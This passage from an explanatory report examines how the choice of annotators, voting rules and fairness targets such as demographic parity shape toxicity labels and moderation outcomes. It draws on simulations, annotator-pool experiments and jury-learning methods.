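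The same circularity makes annotators look reliable, because each person's vote helps decide the label used to check it. If three people labelled comments by tossing coins, each would match the majority 75% of the time. Someone who labelled every comment in the full dataset non-toxic would be right 92% of the time.

The circularity is only partial, since majority voting matched 92% of the ground truth in the experiment by Lazier and colleagues. Ties, missing ratings or a different cut-off could account for the other 8%, but neither study explains how it obtained its Jigsaw ground truth.

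Measuring Hate Speech has a similar problem, since its scores come from a statistical model of the annotators' ratings. Crowd Judgement is a better test of accuracy because its ground truth is a record of what defendants later did, which does not depend on the votes. As with COMPAS, though, that record may be biased. Weighting annotators by accuracy helped on Crowd Judgement, but predicting reoffending is a different task from judging toxicity, and the dataset's 20 judgements per case are far more than most toxicity datasets have.

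### Equal toxic shares as a goal

Singer and colleagues chose demographic parity mainly because researchers can measure it without knowing any true labels. They add that it is the most widely used fairness measure in practice.

Labelling the same share of comments toxic for every group may be the wrong goal if people attack some groups more often than others. In Civil Comments, the toxic share is 14% for comments that mention women, 21% for those that mention transgender people and 28% for those that mention homosexuality, compared with 8% overall. Lowering the 28% to 8% would mean relabelling about 2,200 of the 3,100 toxic comments that mention homosexuality as non-toxic. If most of those 2,200 are attacks, a classifier trained on the new labels would learn to label such attacks non-toxic.

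Some of the difference could instead come from annotators who mistake any mention of homosexuality for an insult. The parity gap is the same size whichever explanation is right, so it cannot show how much to correct.

Singer and colleagues themselves describe an even-handed annotator who would fail the parity test. This annotator labels 80% of one kind of post toxic and 20% of another, whichever group the post concerns. If the first kind makes up three quarters of one group's posts and one quarter of the other's, the annotator labels 65% of the first group's posts toxic and 35% of the second's. Making these shares equal would mean treating similar posts differently.

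A looser limit could allow for a real difference between groups. But developers would have to know the size of that difference to set the limit, and parity was attractive because it seemed to avoid needing true labels.

Goel and Faltings (2019), in *Crowdsourcing with Fairness, Diversity and Budget Constraints*, instead require the errors in the collected labels to be fair, while making the labels as accurate as possible. This approach would not penalise annotators for reporting that one group receives more abuse. But to apply it to toxicity, someone would first have to decide whose judgement counts as correct.

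## Simulations and experiments that vary who votes and how votes are counted

Who judges a set of comments probably matters more than whether a developer averages the judgements or takes a majority vote. The best evidence comes from simulations by Chen and Lee, although their method probably exaggerates the effect. The simulations also suggest that a very low or very high cut-off can change group gaps more than a realistic change of moderators does.

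### Simulated moderation teams

Chen and Lee used 16,221 US respondents' judgements of 102,463 comments from Kumar and colleagues' dataset. In each run, they drew a team of 20 respondents with a chosen demographic mix, such as 90% men, while keeping other characteristics close to those of the US population. For each comment that anyone on the team had rated, they picked one member who had rated it and removed the comment if that member had said it should be removed. They repeated this with 2,000 teams for each mix.

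They measured a group's protection as the share of perceived toxicity that removal eliminates:

protection = (mean toxicity before removal − mean toxicity of remaining comments) / mean toxicity before removal

Both means use only that group's own ratings. Suppose a group rates eight comments 0.5 and two comments 3, for a mean of 1. If the team removes one of the two worst comments, the mean of the other nine is 0.78, so protection is 22%. The calculation ignores who wrote a comment and whom it attacks, so it compares annotator groups, not author or target groups.

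Groups were better protected when more of the moderators belonged to them. As the share of men among moderators rose from 10% to 90%, women's protection fell from 22.5% to 12%. With few lesbian, gay or bisexual (LGB) moderators, protection was 10% for LGB users and 18% for others. LGB users and others were equally protected only when about 40% of moderators were LGB, compared with 6% of the US population. Black users' protection reached nearly 30% when teams were mostly Black, but with almost every other mix they were the least protected racial group.

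Chen and Lee also modelled teams on four real populations. With a team that matched the US population, protection was 17.5% for women and 14.9% for men. With a team that matched Reddit's moderators, three quarters of whom are men, it was 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men, so the gap reversed. LGB and Black users had the least protection with every team.

### When moderators supply their group's only rating

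In this simulation, a moderator's opinion can count twice, because someone who wants a comment removed has usually also rated it as toxic, and that rating goes into their group's average. Chen and Lee's figures on the number of ratings from each group imply that the moderator's own rating is the only one from their group for about half the comments that LGB moderators decide, 59% for Black moderators and 87% for Hispanic moderators. Even a small group picked at random would seem better protected when its members moderate, because people remove what they personally find toxic.

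The results for Hispanic users suggest that this effect is large. Their protection was 26.6% with the team that matched the US population and about 15% with the other three teams. But only the 12% of comments that a Hispanic respondent rated can count towards Hispanic users' protection. The team that matched the population has about three Hispanic members, who rated about 80 comments in total. The other 17 members rated more than 500, of which about 60 would also have a Hispanic rating. Hispanic moderators therefore decided more than half of the comments used to measure Hispanic users' protection, although they made up 14% of the team. When Chen and Lee repeated the comparison with estimated judgements, which weaken this link, the gap between this team and the others was 2.5 to 4 percentage points instead of 11 or 12.

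### Changing the voting rule

When one randomly chosen moderator decides, the chance of removal equals the share of the moderator pool that would remove the comment. That share is also the expected average label, so this rule can stand in for averaging. Chen and Lee compared the one-moderator rule with majority votes of 3, 5, 10 and 20 people, a four-out-of-five supermajority, and a rule that removes a comment if any of five people objects.

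These rules require several people's judgements of the same comment, but most comments have only about five ratings from the whole pool. Chen and Lee therefore trained a model to estimate the probability that each respondent would remove each comment. The model used the comment's text, the respondent's demographics and numbers learned from that person's other judgements. Its AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.74 for a model that used only the text.

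The model made the groups too similar, with gaps on the most toxic comments about half as large as in the real judgements. To correct this, Chen and Lee adjusted each group's probabilities to match how often its members removed comments that the group had rated as similarly toxic. This increased the gaps on the most toxic comments to 69% to 81% of their observed size. But the correction probably brings back some of the double counting. If the only Black respondent to rate a comment found it extremely toxic, the correction can raise the estimated probability of removal for every other Black respondent.

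The table shows gaps in protection, in percentage points. The first number in each cell is the gap when the first-named group makes up 10% of moderators, and the second is the gap when it makes up 90%.

| Rule | Women − men | LGB − non-LGB | Black − White |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | −3.7 / +8.3 | −5.9 / +4.8 | −5.4 / +6.0 |
| Majority of 3 | −3.3 / +8.3 | −6.0 / +3.6 | −5.7 / +5.3 |
| Majority of 5 | −3.0 / +8.1 | −5.9 / +2.9 | −5.7 / +4.8 |
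| Four out of 5 | −1.2 / +3.9 | −2.7 / +0.8 | −2.8 / +1.7 |
| Any one of 5 | −11.9 / +21.1 | −13.8 / +18.6 | −11.7 / +20.5 |
| Majority of 10 | −2.1 / +6.6 | −4.7 / +1.5 | −4.7 / +3.2 |
| Majority of 20 | −2.2 / +7.1 | −5.1 / +1.4 | −5.1 / +3.3 |

Raising a group's share of moderators shifted the gap in that group's favour under every rule. Replacing one reviewer with a majority vote of five changed the LGB gap by at most 1.9 points, while raising the LGB share from 10% to 90% changed it by about 9 to 11 points.

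Real moderator pools differ much less than that. Across the four teams modelled on real populations, the LGB gap ranged from −6.4 to −3.9 points with one reviewer and from −6.4 to −4.2 with a majority of five. It ranged from −15.6 to −7.6 when any one of five people could remove a comment, and from −3.0 to −1.9 when four of the five had to agree. For these teams, the number of votes needed to remove a comment mattered more than which team voted, although moving from one reviewer to a majority of five made little difference. The four-out-of-five rule removes fewer comments, so it probably protects everyone less, and its narrower gaps are not necessarily an improvement.

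When a majority of five moderators decided, LGB users had equal protection only if about 70% of moderators were LGB, up from about 40% in the main simulation. Black users had the same protection as White users only if about 60% of moderators were Black. Some increase makes sense because if 40% of moderators are LGB, they make 40% of the decisions when one person decides but form a majority on only 32% of five-person panels.

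However, most of the increase from 40% to 70% probably comes from the estimated judgements. The one-reviewer results in the table almost certainly use those estimates too, since they differ from the results of the main simulation. If the LGB gap changes steadily between the two values in each cell, protection becomes equal at an LGB share of about 54% with one reviewer and 64% with a majority of five. The voting rule would then account for about 10 of the 30 points.

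### Three pools of annotators

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* varied the annotators but kept the comments and the aggregation rule the same. Annotators in three US pools (African American, LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who were neither) rated 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. The researchers chose a third of the comments for mentioning African Americans and another third for mentioning LGBTQ people. Each pool gave every comment five ratings on a four-point scale.

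Overall, the pools were almost equally strict. The odds of a more toxic rating were 4% lower in the control pool than in the LGBTQ pool, and the control and African American pools did not differ significantly. Differences were larger for some harms. Control annotators had 29% lower odds of seeing a threat than African American annotators, but 7% higher odds of seeing an insult.

The pools disagreed more about individual comments. The average ratings from the African American and LGBTQ pools each differed from the control pool's by at least one point on about 12% of comments, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. About 71% of those comments mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of the comments on which the averages were equal. Some of this disagreement is probably chance. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, the averages of two sets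 of five ratings from the same pool will differ by at least one point about 11% of the time.

The researchers then trained a model on each pool's average labels and tested it on template sentences, whose correct labels do not depend on any vote. The table shows each model's BPSN AUC for several identity terms. A low value means that the model often rates harmless sentences containing the term as more toxic than toxic sentences without it.

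| Term | Trained on LGBTQ pool | Trained on African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| queer | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| homosexual | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| muslim | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| black | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The LGBTQ pool's model did better than the control pool's model on the first four terms, though only slightly on "gay". The African American pool's model did better than the control on "muslim" but worse on "gay" and "queer". So ratings from one marginalised group did not reliably reduce bias against another.

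Which pool's model performed best also depended on the test. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech classifiers, the LGBTQ pool's model had the highest AUC (0.79, compared with 0.75 for the control pool's model and 0.71 for the African American pool's). On Civil Comments, whose labels come from a general pool of annotators, the same model had the lowest AUC (0.87, compared with 0.90 and 0.91).

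The researchers trained only one model per pool, so some of these differences could be ordinary variation between training runs. They also did not train models on majority labels, so the experiment cannot show whether the choice of annotators matters more than the rule for combining their labels. Because they published the individual ratings, someone could train models on both kinds of label from each pool and compare the two effects.

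### Different annotators from the same pool

Labels can also change when the new annotators come from the same pool. Mitchell Gordon, then a PhD student at Stanford University, told VentureBeat that his team had simulated re-collecting a popular toxicity dataset with other randomly chosen annotators. He said "something like 40%" of the labels would flip, because each depended on a majority vote among only a few people.

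Gordon made this estimate in an email to a journalist and did not name the dataset. The estimate cannot apply to all of Civil Comments, where 8% of comments are toxic. If that share stayed the same, at most 16% of labels could flip, and only if every toxic comment became non-toxic and an equal number of non-toxic comments became toxic.

For a contested post, though, 40% of the pool could plausibly call it toxic. Two panels of five people from that pool would then give the post different majority labels 43% of the time. Averaging would not solve the problem, because the two panels' averages would differ by at least 0.4 about a third of the time.

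*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows how many individual opinions a majority label can miss. To separate real opinions from careless answers, the study used about 100,000 repeat annotations in Jigsaw's data, where a person had judged the same comment again. If someone departs from their usual answer with probability f, two of their answers will differ with probability 2f(1 − f). Among comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, 29% of repeated answers differed, so f was about 0.18.

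After adjusting for these lapses, they tested a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority label. Its AUC was only 0.73 against individual annotators' usual answers, and it caught only 49% of toxic judgements because the rest were on comments that most annotators considered non-toxic.

### Choosing a jury

Developers could instead decide whose opinions a classifier should follow. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed a way to do this with existing datasets:

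1. A model learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment, much as a streaming service predicts how a customer would rate a film.
2. The developer or moderator decides who should fill the seats on a jury, usually 12. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022), the moderator of a parenting forum might want eight parents.
3. The system fills the seats with randomly chosen annotators who fit the description, and repeats this 100 times.
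4. It combines the predicted answers within each jury and reports the result of the median jury.

The jurors vote only if their answers are categories. If their answers are ratings on a scale, the system averages them, so the person choosing the jury still needs a cut-off to decide which comments are toxic.

The researchers trained the model on Kumar and colleagues' five-point ratings. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that gives each comment one score. The improvement was greatest for Black annotators' ratings, where the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

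The researchers then asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries, and analysed 16 of the designs. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset's own annotator pool and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. They changed an average of 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that annotators disagreed about. But that figure combines the effects of choosing different people and using a different model, and it doesn't show whether the gap between any two target groups narrowed.

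The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. Suppose the cut-off for toxicity is 1 and the model predicts a rating of 1.4 from one group and 0.7 from another. A jury with six members from each group averages 1.05, so the comment is labeled toxic. Giving one seat from the first group to the second lowers the average to 0.99 and changes the label to non-toxic.

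### Asking the group that a post targets

Fleisig and colleagues point out that whoever selects a jury may misidentify the group under attack or choose people who share their views. Their system instead uses one model to predict which group a post targets and another to predict how annotators from that group would rate it, based on the annotators' demographics and their answers to questions about their online experiences.

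The system's estimate of the target group's mean rating was off by an average of 0.59 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.76 for a model that used only the text. That is still a large error for deciding individual cases. In Sap and colleagues' study, for example, Black and white participants' average ratings of anti-Black posts differed by only 0.26 points on a five-point scale. The system also had trouble identifying the target. In a check of 100 comments, it named exactly the right groups for 58% and at least partly matched them for 81%.

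Fleisig and colleagues suggest using the predicted opinions to find posts that need more ratings from a particular community or a decision from a human moderator. They warn that these predictions cannot replace adequate representation among the annotators.

### The value judgement that remains

Choosing a panel makes it clear whose opinions count, but someone still has to decide who should be on it. Gordon and colleagues say that jury learning makes the process fairer without guaranteeing a fair result. A developer could leave out a relevant group or choose racist jurors, and a platform could use its jury to avoid blame for its decisions. The researchers recommend that organisations publish the make-up of their juries so that the people affected can challenge it.

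Automatic selection involves a value judgement too. A system that follows the target group's opinion gives that group priority over the author and other readers, and its designers have to defend that choice. They also still have to choose between averaging and voting when members of the target group disagree.

Keeping an existing dataset's annotators is also a choice of panel. In the dataset that Gordon and colleagues used, that panel is 74% White.
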